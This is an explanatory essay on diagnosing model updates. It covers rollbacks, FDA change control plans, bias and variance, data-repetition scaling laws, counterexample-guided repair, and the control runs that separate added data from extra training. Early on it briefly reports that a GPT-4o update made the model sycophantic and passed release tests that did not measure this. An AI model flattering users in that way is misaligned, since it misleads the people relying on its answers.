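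A rollback is a stronger test of what caused a fault than a fix that adds something new, because the company has already observed the old version in service. If the fault appears with the update and disappears when the old weights return, the update very probably caused it. A rollback doesn't show which part of the update caused the fault. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with only some of the changes. If the fault required a combination of changes, removing any one of several might have fixed it, and no single change would be the cause.

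Waymo could in principle have done the same with its August release, since it knew the fault had first appeared there. Instead, it added a correction on top. That may well have been safer if the release had also improved the cars in other ways, but it meant Waymo gave up the clearest available test of the diagnosis.

OpenAI's account also shows how a bad update can pass its checks. The update did well in offline tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A/B tests are controlled comparisons with users assigned at random, so they avoid most of the problems in the Waymo record, but they can only detect faults that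 somebody measures.

### Approving an update without explaining it

A regulator doesn't always need to know why a model improved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects medical device manufacturers to seek a new review before making a significant change to a device. This process suits scanners better than software that a manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

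The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, calls for a plan with three parts. The first lists the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update to users. It includes acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer sets before it has a new model to test. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

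A program that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays may do badly on images from a new type of scanner. Under such a plan, the manufacturer might retrain it on added images from that scanner, then test the new version on images kept out of training. The plan might require the program to find at least 90% of pneumonia cases on the new scanner and to do no worse than before on the old ones. The new version can go into use only if it meets both conditions.

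This protects patients from several of the mistakes described above. The manufacturer can't choose a flattering measure afterwards, and a test on the old scanners can catch regressions that a rise in overall accuracy would hide. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider each modification separately as well as all of them together, which would have been useful advice for the GPT-4o update.

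But such a plan counts "retrain on images from the new scanner" as a single modification, although it combines new images with extra training. The program would also pass if another twenty epochs on the old images had been enough. Passing shows that the new version is acceptable, but not whether the added images made it so.

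## Theory: which errors more data removes and what repeated passes do

Theory can predict which kinds of error more data should remove, and roughly how far extra passes over old data can substitute for new data. It can't show whether new data or extra training improved a particular product.

### Variance, bias and noise

Suppose the cat team collected a hundred separate training sets of the same size from the same source, trained a classifier on each, and then ran all hundred classifiers on three pictures.

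The first picture shows a fluffy cat. Seventy classifiers label it "cat" and thirty label it "dog". Most of the training sets were good enough for this picture, but the thirty classifiers that got it wrong were trained on unlucky ones. Error that depends on which training set a classifier happened to get is called variance.

The second image shows a hairless cat. Ninety-five classifiers label it "dog", although a better network could recognise the cat from the same pixels. The team may have chosen a network too small to tell hairless cats from dogs. This error is called bias, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of unfairness.

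The third picture is so dark and blurred that the animal could be a cat or a dog. Of the animals that would produce exactly this picture, 60% are cats and 40% are dogs. Every classifier answers "cat", which is the best possible answer but still wrong 40% of the time. This error is noise, and no model that sees only the picture can avoid it.

| Picture | Answers | Error rate | Source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
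| Fluffy cat | 70 "cat", 30 "dog" | 30% | Variance | More pictures of the same kind |
| Hairless cat | 5 "cat", 95 "dog" | 95% | Bias | A different model |
| Dark, blurred animal | 100 "cat" | 40% | Noise | Better pictures |

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use this split to explain why a classifier makes more errors on one group of people than on another, and they match remedies to sources in the same way. They define the bias on a picture as 1 if most classifiers miss the best possible answer and 0 if most give it. The variance is the share of classifiers that disagree with the majority. Variance adds to the error when the majority is right but reduces it when the majority is wrong, because the dissenters are then right. On the hairless cat, the majority is wrong and 5% of classifiers disagree with it, so the error is 1 − 0.05, or 95%.

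So more data can make some errors worse. Larger training sets bring the classifiers closer to agreement, and if most still misclassify hairless cats, the five that were right will tend to misclassify them too. If the deployed model was one of those five, the team would record a regression.

More data can sometimes correct the majority's error. If hairless cats are very rare, training sets of this size may all contain too few of them, while a much larger set would contain enough. Comparing a hundred classifiers trained on sets of the same size can't reveal whether the error comes from that shortage or from a poor choice of model.

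The argument also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones and as the pictures the model will be used on. Chen and colleagues do not analyze problems with the origin of the data. In Balayn and colleagues' scenario, where every living room had a television, more living rooms from the same source would have had one too. The team would have needed different pictures more than a larger set. Adding examples chosen because the model failed on them changes both the size and the make-up of the training set, and this theory covers only the size.

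### Reading a learning curve

No team trains a hundred classifiers on a hundred new datasets, but any team can train on parts of the data it has. A learning curve plots the error on held-out examples against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues assume that, once the training set is large enough, the curve has the form

error = *f* + *k* × *n*^(−β),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *f*, *k* and β are constants fitted to the results. The second term shrinks as data accumulates. The floor *f* is the bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data from the same source.

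The two hypothetical teams below each have 10,000 examples and a 20% error rate. β is 0.5 for both, so quadrupling the data halves the part of the error above the floor.

| Training examples | Team A, floor 2% | Team B, floor 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 38% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 27.5% | 20.8% |
| 10,000 (all they have) | 20% | 20% |
| 40,000 (predicted) | 11% | 19% |

Team A should buy more data, but Team B would pay for 30,000 examples and gain only one percentage point. Both teams can learn this before buying anything, because the first three rows use data they already own. The captioning team in Holstein and colleagues' study, which estimated its data needs by trial and error, could have started the same way.

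Team B still has to find out whether its floor is bias or noise. The simplest test is to train a more flexible model on the same examples. The noise is the same for any two models that use the same inputs, so if the floor drops, at least part of it was bias. Estimating noise directly is much harder. Chen and colleagues tried three methods on census data about men's incomes and got upper limits on the noise of 4%, 19% and 29%.

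The same census data shows that more data can reduce one of a model's faults but not another. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, a gap of 6 points. It also wrongly labelled 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women as high earners, a gap of about 8 points. From the fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would reduce the first gap to about 4 points and leave the second at about 8. The figure for high-earning women has a margin of 6.4 points either way, so the improvement in the first gap is uncertain. There is better evidence that collecting more records of the same kind would not have reduced the second gap.

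Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded facts may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a finer breakdown of management jobs might help more than adding people to the dataset. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors. Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting more reviews of the less represented gender could eliminate this gap.

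A learning curve for a neural network can also mix the effect of more data with the effect of more training. If the team trains for ten epochs at every size, the run on 2,500 examples makes a quarter as many updates as the run on 10,000, so some of the slope comes from the additional updates. The census result avoids this problem because random forests have no epochs. With a neural network, the team should train at each size until the validation error stops improving, and repeat each run several times to average out random variation between runs.

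Some curves don't have the expected shape. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly tables of the kind a business might keep. In about 14% of the curves, the error rose significantly at some point as data was added, or the usual pattern of diminishing returns broke down. The share was 1.5% for decision trees but 28% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) says that many practitioners dismiss such curves as artificial, but that nobody had shown them to be absent from real data. A team that fits the formula to three points and extrapolates would not notice such a bend.

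### What another pass is worth

Instead of finding new examples, a team can train on the old ones again. The best-known estimate of how much this helps comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained more than 400 language models from scratch, with up to 9 billion weights, on text collections of different sizes, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For the same amount of computation, a smaller collection meant more epochs, or passes over the data, so they could compare repeated text with fresh text.

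They assume that each repeat of the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, the total value of *U* units of data after *R* repeats is

*U* + (1 − δ)*U* + (1 − δ)²*U* + … + (1 − δ)^*R* *U*.

Setting *R** = (1 − δ)/δ and approximating the sum with an exponential gives the usual form:

*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**)).

Here *D′* is the amount of fresh data that would have been equally useful. *R* counts only the passes after the first, so four epochs mean three repeats. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to 182 training runs and got an *R** of 15.39, which means each repeat is about 6% less useful than the one before.

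For 100 units of data and four passes, *R*/*R** is 3/15.39, or 0.195, and 1 − e^(−0.195) is 0.177. Multiplying by 15.39 and by 100 gives 273, and adding the 100 units from the first pass gives 373.

| Passes over 100 units | Units processed | Worth in fresh units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 197 |
| 4 | 400 | 373 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 781 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,517 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 |

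Training for four passes over a dataset works almost as well as training for one pass over four times as much data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. By the fortieth pass, repeating the whole dataset helps only about as much as adding 8% as much new data.

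Early on, extra passes can have nearly the same effect as new data. A team that adds pictures and trains for longer would probably see the kind of improvement it expected, but the longer training alone might have produced much of it.

The formula gives a rough estimate for the cat classifier, which had ten extra epochs on 50,000 old pictures and 5,000 new cats, if we assume that it holds for pictures and applies to the old and new ones separately. Going from ten passes to twenty over the old pictures would be worth about 205,000 fresh pictures, and ten passes over the new cats would be worth about 39,000. The extra passes over old pictures would therefore supply 84% of the total gain. Only 5,000 of the old pictures show cats, and the extra passes over those would be worth about 20,000 fresh cat pictures, so the new pictures would supply two-thirds of the gain for cats. On this estimate, most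 of the rise in overall accuracy would come from longer training, but most of the improvement on cats would come from the new pictures.

### Revisions to the formula

The value of *R** varies widely between sets of experiments. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the same formula to their own language models and got about 7.8. They also refitted it to the 2023 runs, with a different baseline and selection of runs, and got 38.7. The table below shows what each value would mean for 100 units of data.

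| Value of *R** | Worth of four passes | Worth of forty passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 349 | 872 |
| 15.4 | 373 | 1,517 |
| 38.7 | 389 | 2,558 |

The estimate for four passes barely changes, while the estimate for forty passes triples. The claim that a few extra passes have a similar effect to new data is therefore much more reliable than any claim about when extra passes stop helping.

A more serious problem is that *D′* can only rise or level off, whereas real models can get worse if they train too long on the same data. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left out runs in which extra epochs had clearly done harm. Lovelace and colleagues count every pass as fresh data but add a penalty to the loss:

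penalty = *P* × *R* × (*N*/*U*),

where *N* is the number of weights and *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster for a large model on a small dataset. In their runs with repeated data, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss, against 58% for the older formula. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a similar balance for small specialised datasets: the loss on the training data keeps falling while the gap between training and test loss keeps growing. The test loss can then fall at first and rise later.

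The number of useful passes also grows with dataset size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With a constant learning rate, each pass over *N* examples helps nearly as much as the same amount of fresh data while the number of passes is far below the logarithm of *N*. Far above that, further passes add almost nothing. Under different assumptions, *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) also derives a threshold that rises with *N*.

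Yan, Wen and colleagues then trained a language model on collections of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens and found how many passes it took for repeated data to fall to three-quarters of the value of fresh data. By their fitted line, it took four or five passes for the smallest collection and five or six for the largest. The 2023 formula gives about eleven passes for any size. Their constant learning rate may explain part of the difference, and they note that the logarithm in their theorem depends on it.

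How the team trains can matter even more. Min's *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a billion tokens. Tuning the batch size raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Regrouping the documents into new sequences on every pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary raised it to 32. For a model a tenth of the size, the best number rose from 40 to 112 and then to 240 with the same changes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a combination of repeated passes, stronger limits on the weights, larger models and averaging over several models matched the baseline with an estimated 5.17 times less data. An apparent shortage of data may therefore be partly the result of poor training methods.

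All these results are poor guides to fixing a model with a small amount of added data. The language-model runs started from random weights and made many passes over a large, general collection. A team fixing a deployed model starts from weights already trained on the old data, and it may add only a few thousand examples of one kind. The formulas also predict average loss on text like the training text, so they are little help in predicting whether a model will still label hairless cats as dogs.

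Repeating smaller and more specialised datasets has given mixed results. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), too many repeats of a small target dataset raised the loss, contrary to the 2023 formula. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), on a classifier for particle physics, reports that the loss could start rising after a few repeated passes. But in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), language models learned more from repeating a small set of long worked solutions than from a larger set. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compared ordinary training with training on an endless supply of fresh examples. Test performance was similar in most realistic cases, but the gap was larger when examples were few. These results give no general limit on repetition, so a team adding a small patch has to measure how many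 passes help.

### Adding failures in a loop

Teams seldom retrain only once, and an obvious question is whether the cycle of finding failures and retraining on them ever finishes.

Computer scientists have studied a strict version called counterexample-guided repair. It needs a specification, which states what outputs are acceptable for every input in some region. For a network that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions, the specification might require a hard left turn whenever another aircraft approaches from the right within certain distances and speeds. A program called a verifier then either proves that the network meets the specification or produces a counterexample, an input on which it doesn't. The loop has three steps:

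1. The verifier looks for a counterexample. If there is none, the loop ends.
2. The repair program adds the counterexample to its list.
3. It changes the weights so that the network handles every input on the list correctly, while keeping some measure of performance as good as possible, and returns to step 1.

Some versions carry out step 3 by adding the counterexamples to the training set and retraining. Unlike the cat team's process, the loop stops only when there is a proof that no failures remain in the region.

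Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when the loop is guaranteed to end. They show that if it ends, no other weights that meet the specification score better on the chosen measure (or no nearby weights do, if step 3 searches only locally). Whether the loop is guaranteed to end depends on the model.

| Model and conditions | Must the loop end? |
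|---|---|
| Linear model, linear specification | Yes |
| Single neuron, each input limited to a range | Yes |
| Neural network, inputs limited to a bounded region | Left open |
| Neural network, unlimited inputs | No |
| Any of these, if the verifier returns just any counterexample | No |

The first four rows assume that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, the input that violates the specification most. For a linear model, the worst violation lies at a corner of the input region. Once a corner is on the list, every later repaired model handles it correctly. A region with flat sides has finitely many corners, so the loop must end. It may still take a long time, since a region defined by ranges for 30 inputs has over a billion corners.

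This argument fails for a full neural network, where the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues constructed a small network with unlimited inputs for which the counterexamples grow towards infinity and the loop never ends. They couldn't settle whether the loop always ends when inputs are limited, which is the case that matters most in practice because real specifications usually limit them.

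The last row has a simple proof. It uses a model with one weight, θ, that outputs θ − *x* for inputs *x* between 0 and 1. The specification says that the output must never be negative, and the repair must keep θ as close to zero as it can, so the correct value is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample finds *x* = 1 first, and one repair sets θ to 1. Another verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each is a real failure, and each repair raises θ just far enough to fix it. But θ never passes 1/2, so the model keeps failing on the upper half of the inputs.

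A team that retrains on the failures users report is like the second verifier. It can fix every reported failure and never reach the worst ones. The comparison isn't exact, because ordinary retraining usually changes a model's answers on more than the reported inputs, while the repair in the proof changes as little as possible.

In practice, the risk that the loop never ends seems smaller than the proof suggests. Boetius and colleagues repaired image classifiers, aircraft controllers and other small networks with both kinds of verifier, and in a conference talk, Boetius reported no case in which the loop failed to end. For the two larger types of network, accepting any counterexample often took more rounds but was usually faster overall, because finding the worst counterexample each time was slow.

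Another of their experiments connects the loop with bias. They repaired linear models that help a database locate its records, under a specification that capped the prediction error. Because only the corners matter for such models, they could skip the loop and solve for the best weights directly, which finds a repair whenever one exists. This method repaired 72% of the models, while two existing loop methods repaired 30% and 58%. No linear model could have met the specification in the other 28% of cases, so adding counterexamples could not have helped. When they relaxed the cap by half, the direct method repaired 97%.

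Even if the loop ends, the repaired network is guaranteed to satisfy only the specification. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a cat, so specifications for image classifiers usually cover something narrower, such as requiring that tiny changes to a given picture leave the answer unchanged. Only the performance measure in step 3 protects correct answers elsewhere. That measure can be an average, so the repaired network may still get some inputs wrong that the original got right.

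The method in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) avoids the loop for neural networks too. A logic solver searches directly for weights that meet the specification, changing only a few of them and staying close to the original model. This search is harder than verification because the solver has to consider every possible input for every possible choice of weights. The method could handle networks with up to a few hundred weights, while the modest image classifier in the cat example has about ten million.

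## How control runs separate added data from extra training

Theory gives only a rough idea of how much of an improvement comes from new examples and how much from longer training. A team can measure both by training a few more models, each with part of the fix left out.

### Splitting an improvement into its parts

The score of a trained model depends on its training data *D*, the amount of training *T*, the starting weights *W* and chance:

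score = *f*(*D*, *T*, *W*) + chance.

Here *f* is the average score over many runs with the same data, amount of training and kind of starting weights. Chance is the difference between one run's score and that average.

Suppose the deployed cat classifier recognises 60% of the cats in its test set. The team adds new cat pictures and trains for twice as long, and the new model recognises 78%. To find out what caused the 18-point gain, the team trains one model on the old data for twice as long and another on the enlarged data for the original length. All four models start from random weights, and each score is averaged over enough runs to cancel out random variation.

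| | Old data | Old data plus new cats |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount of training | 60% (deployed) | 70% |
| Twice the training | 66% | 78% (the fix) |

Extra training alone adds 6 points, and the new pictures alone add 10. The other 2 points appear only when the team makes both changes, and statisticians call them the interaction. The new pictures are worth 10 points with the original amount of training but 12 with twice as much. In general,

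retrained − deployed = data effect + training effect + interaction + chance,

where the interaction in this case is 78 − 70 − 66 + 60 = 2.

The new pictures add 12 points in the long runs and 10 in the short ones, and both figures are correct for their amount of training. The interaction can also be negative. It would be −4 if the fix had reached only 72%, because the new pictures and the extra training would have corrected some of the same errors. The team could then have had 10 of the total 12-point gain from the new pictures without any extra training.

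The 10-point gain from added data may have more than one cause. To check, the team could train a fifth model for the original amount of training, replacing the added cat pictures with the same number of ordinary pictures collected in the same way as the original set. If this model recognises 67% of cats, then 7 of the 10 points come from having more pictures of any kind, and only 3 from choosing cats. This would help a team judge whether to keep paying extra to find cats its model gets wrong.

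Even those 3 points have two possible explanations. The new pictures may show kinds of cat that were missing from the old set, or they may only raise the share of cats, so that the model answers "cat" more often. To test the second explanation, the team could repeat the old cat pictures until cats make up the same share of the training set as they do with the new pictures. The team should also check accuracy on dogs, since a model that answers "cat" more often will mistake more dogs for cats.

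| Control run | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and training, new random start | Chance alone | Whether data or training caused the gain |
| Old data, extra training | Extra training alone | Why the added data helped |
| Old and new data, original training | That the gain depended on extra training | Whether quantity or choice of examples mattered |
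| Old data plus equally many ordinary examples | More data of any kind | Whether content or class balance mattered |
| Old data with the old cats repeated | A larger share of cats | Which of the new pictures helped |

Correcting labels is easier to test than adding pictures. The control uses the same examples with their old labels, so the two training sets are the same size, and training on each for the same number of epochs also means the same number of updates.

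A team that continues from the deployed weights can't fill the whole two-by-two table, because the model can't learn from new pictures without some further training. The team can still compare continued training on the old data with continued training on the old and new data together. In the example, the difference is 12 points, which is the data effect plus the interaction. This is probably the figure the team needs, since it would have trained the model longer in either case.

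### Epochs, updates and computation

The control run has to match the run on the added data in amount of training, but at a fixed batch size, runs on datasets of different sizes can't match in both epochs and updates. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) gives the number of updates as *E* × *n* / *B* for *E* epochs over *n* images in batches of *B*. Ten epochs in batches of 100 take 4,000 updates on 40,000 images, and 4,500 after the team adds 5,000 more.

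If both runs get the same number of epochs, the run on the larger set gets 500 extra updates, which favours the added data. If both get the same number of updates, the model trained on the larger set sees the old pictures fewer times, so it may do slightly worse on them, and the team could wrongly blame the new pictures. A cautious team could train the old-data control for both 10 and 11.25 epochs, which take 4,000 and 4,500 updates. If the fix beats both controls, the result doesn't depend on whether the team matches epochs or updates.

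For an addition of this size, the choice between matching epochs and matching updates is unlikely to matter much. Tokui and colleagues matched epochs, which gave their retraining run only modestly more updates because their addition was also small. The choice matters more when one training set is many times the size of the other.

Khan and Misri (2026) ran such a control in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a model that reads a message, such as a support ticket, and picks an answer from a list of options. They first used four epochs for every training set, which meant 12 updates for the smallest set of 143 examples and 160 for the full set of 2,818. Accuracy was 74.3% after training on the smallest set and 86.9% after training on the full one. They then trained on the 143 examples for 54 epochs, or 162 updates, and accuracy rose to 76.2%. Extra training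 therefore closed 1.9 points of the 12.6-point gap. With 564 examples, matching the full set's number of updates also added 1.9 points, out of a gap of 8.2.

Neither gain was statistically significant. A second ordinary four-epoch run on 564 examples scored 80.9%, slightly more than the long run's 80.6%, so chance could account for the improvement. The experiment makes it likely that most of the gap came from the data, but Khan and Misri point out that it can't prove this, because the long runs repeated the same few examples many times. With 143 examples, longer training also raised the average mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy from 6.7% to 20.6%.

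If the network, batch size and input size stay the same, runs with equal numbers of updates also use equal computation. This no longer holds if the batch size changes. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) explains that fixing the number of epochs favours small batches, which allow more updates, while fixing the number of updates may favour large batches, which cover more examples. Runs with equal computation can also differ in how much effective training they provide. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) treats computation as proportional to the batch size times the number of updates, but the effective length of training as the learning rate times the number of updates. Halving the batch size at the same computation and learning rate therefore doubles the effective training. A higher learning rate can compensate for a larger batch until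 the updates become unstable, but using the same batch size throughout is simpler.

### The learning-rate schedule

Two runs with the same number of updates can differ in how far each update moves the weights. Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) showed the effect of this in *Budgeted Training*, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The full run lasted 200 epochs, with a cut in the learning rate halfway through, and reached 94.3% accuracy. Stopping the same run after 100 epochs gave 87.5%. When they moved the cut to epoch 50, so that the shorter run also ended with small steps, the 100-epoch run reached 93.9%.

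Of the 6.9 points the model gained over the second hundred epochs, only 0.4 came from the extra training, and the other 6.5 came from the badly timed schedule. So a team can't use a copy of the model saved halfway through a long run as the short run in a two-by-two comparison. The short run needs its own complete schedule. A schedule that falls in a straight line to zero worked well at almost every length the three researchers tried, giving 94.1% after 50 epochs, 95.4% after 100 and 95.6% after 200.

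If the fix continues training the existing model and raises the learning rate again, the control run must raise it too. Otherwise the control's updates are so small that the model barely changes, and its low score makes the new pictures seem more helpful than they are.

### Starting weights

A control that starts from different weights than the retrained model can hide the effect of new data. If the new pictures raise the score by 4 points but continuing from the old weights lowers it by 4, the retrained model will score no better than a model trained from scratch on the old data.

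Ash and Adams found gaps of about this size on CIFAR-10, but the gaps varied widely between datasets. With one optimiser, continued networks were worse than networks trained from scratch by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and only 0.1 points on photographs of house numbers. For logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, the gap was never more than 0.9 points.

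The gap was wider when the first round used a smaller share of the data. Adding 5,000 pictures to 40,000 would presumably produce a smaller gap than doubling the dataset, as Ash and Adams did. But when they supplied CIFAR-10 to a network 1,000 pictures at a time and continued training after each addition, the network fell steadily further behind one retrained from scratch each time. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less of their ability to learn when the data change gradually than when they change abruptly, as most research assumes they do.

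The settings that closed the gap saved no time, and they produced final weights that had little relation to the starting ones, which in effect erased the first round of training. Ash and Adams proposed multiplying every weight by a number below one, such as 0.6, and adding a little random noise before training resumed. In the experiment with 1,000 pictures at a time, this matched the accuracy of starting over and took much less time. They also applied the method repeatedly to a network that already had all of CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose modestly without any new data. A team that uses this method in its fix therefore has to use it in the control run as well.

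Researchers have since proposed other remedies, and which one works seems to depend on the network. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, raising the learning rate again closed the gap on CIFAR-10, as long as the training program also kept the overall size of the weights constant. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that with penalties on the weights, small models that continued training usually performed better than models trained from scratch. The penalties didn't help VGG-16, a larger network, but resetting some of its weights sometimes did. *Step Out and Seek Around* (2024) objects that most tests of such remedies use small datasets and keep all the old data available, which a company with a very large dataset may not be able to do.

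Some of this research includes its own control runs. Training on a tenth of the data for the usual number of epochs gives a network only a tenth of the updates, so its weights differ from those of a fully trained network because it has had both less data and fewer updates. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) matches the number of updates by training for 1,000 epochs on a tenth of the data and 100 epochs on all of it. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) applies the two-by-two comparison to dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 points in continued networks and by 10.1 points in networks trained from scratch, so almost all of the benefit was unrelated to the starting weights and is not evidence that dropout cures the warm-start problem.

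### How much models differ by chance

The disagreement that Yan and colleagues found between ImageNet networks trained on the same data also occurs on other datasets. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five image datasets and counted how often two of them gave different answers to the same test picture.

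| Dataset | Average accuracy | Answers that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 87.2% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 61.0% | 27.0% |

Accuracy was far more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows how much two models of similar accuracy can disagree. For example, models with 90% and 91% accuracy can differ on between 1% and 19% of inputs.

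Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, does not always make two training runs identical. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. With nothing fixed, two runs differed on about 8% of the pictures. Using the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while using the same order of examples alone made almost no difference. With both fixed, the runs were identical on an ordinary processor but still differed on 3.7% of the pictures on the graphics chips that most teams use, because those chips don't always carry out their arithmetic in the same order.

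Using the same seed for the run with added data and the control run wouldn't make them comparable, because adding 5,000 pictures changes every batch after the shuffle. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that one seed can affect the methods being compared very differently, and recommends varying the seed and reporting the range of results.

Language models' results also vary between runs, and on some tasks far more. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, five times on each of 13 tasks. In judging whether film reviews were positive, two runs agreed on 98% of the answers. On one version of a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, they agreed on only 72%, and accuracy averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. A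 spread that wide suggests that some runs failed to learn the task at all. Larger training sets tended to give steadier results, but the relationship was weak. Zhou and colleagues also cite a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which had used a single fixed seed.

Chance can alter more of a model's decisions than a real change in the data does. Khan and Misri trained four models on their full dataset, and all four scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 9.5% of decisions. When they replaced about a tenth of the training labels with wrong ones, the new model differed from a clean one on only 8.1% of decisions. It got 3.7% of the test items newly wrong and 3.5% newly right. Without the comparison between clean models, someone could easily have attributed these changes to the wrong labels.

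### How many runs a comparison needs

A team needs only a model and a good test set to decide whether to deploy that model. But it has to compare two ways of training to learn whether added data caused the improvement, and each model is just one of many that the same method could have produced.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a standard formula for the smallest difference that is hard to attribute to chance. With *k* runs of each kind, the two averages must differ by at least

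1.645 × √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / *k*),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of run. This keeps false alarms to about 5%.

The standard deviation should be measured on the faulty category, where it can be much larger than on the whole test set. Khan and Misri's four full-data models varied by only 0.1 points overall but by 2.3 points on the 89 test items that involved judging how urgent a message was. For the cat classifier, 2 points seems a reasonable guess. Single runs of the fix and the control would then have to differ by at least 4.7 points. With three runs of each, the averages would have to differ by at least 2.7 points, and with ten of each, by at least 1.5.

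If the true effect equals the threshold, the measured effect will still fall below it half the time. The table below shows how many runs of each kind are needed to detect the effects in the cat example 80% of the time, with the same 5% rate of false alarms.

| Effect | Size | Runs of each kind | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures, original training | 10 points | 1 | 2 |
| Extra training, old data | 6 points | 2 | 4 |
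| New cats instead of ordinary pictures | 3 points | 6 | 12 |
| Interaction | 2 points | 25 | 100 |

Estimating the interaction takes so many runs because the interaction is small and because the estimate combines the chance variation of four kinds of run instead of two. The calculation also assumes that the team already knows the standard deviation. If the team has to estimate it from the same few runs, it needs more runs.

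Bouthillier and colleagues used simulations based on five real tasks to test how researchers usually compare methods. They set the threshold for declaring a winner at about the size of the improvements in published papers. Comparing one run of each method declared a winner about 10% of the time when the methods were equally good, and missed about 75% of real, meaningful differences. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold made false alarms rare but missed about 90% of those differences. They recommend pairing the runs and counting how often the new method wins. The new method counts as better if there is good evidence that it wins more than half the time and its true win rate could plausibly be 75% or higher. This test missed about 30% of meaningful differences and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

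In the same study, drawing a different sample of training and test data changed the results most. The starting weights and the order of examples each had less than half as much effect, measured as variance. Searching for good settings, such as the learning rate, added about as much variation as the starting weights. A team that tries twenty settings for its fix and one for its control is comparing a tuned model with an untuned one, whichever budget it keeps equal between the two.

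Testing every model on the same examples removes some of the noise with no extra work. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), the rate at which two models disagreed shifted by up to 5.6 percentage points depending on the choice of test examples. Differences between two methods tested on the same examples shifted by at most 3.9 percentage points.

### When to stop and which model to keep

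A team can set the length of training in advance or stop when the validation error no longer improves. The second approach makes the runs differ in length, but it lets the team compare how good a model each dataset can produce. If the deployed model was also trained until it stopped improving, extra passes over the old data should add little. If its training ended before that point, extra passes could improve it more, as Tokui and colleagues warned about their own ten-epoch models.

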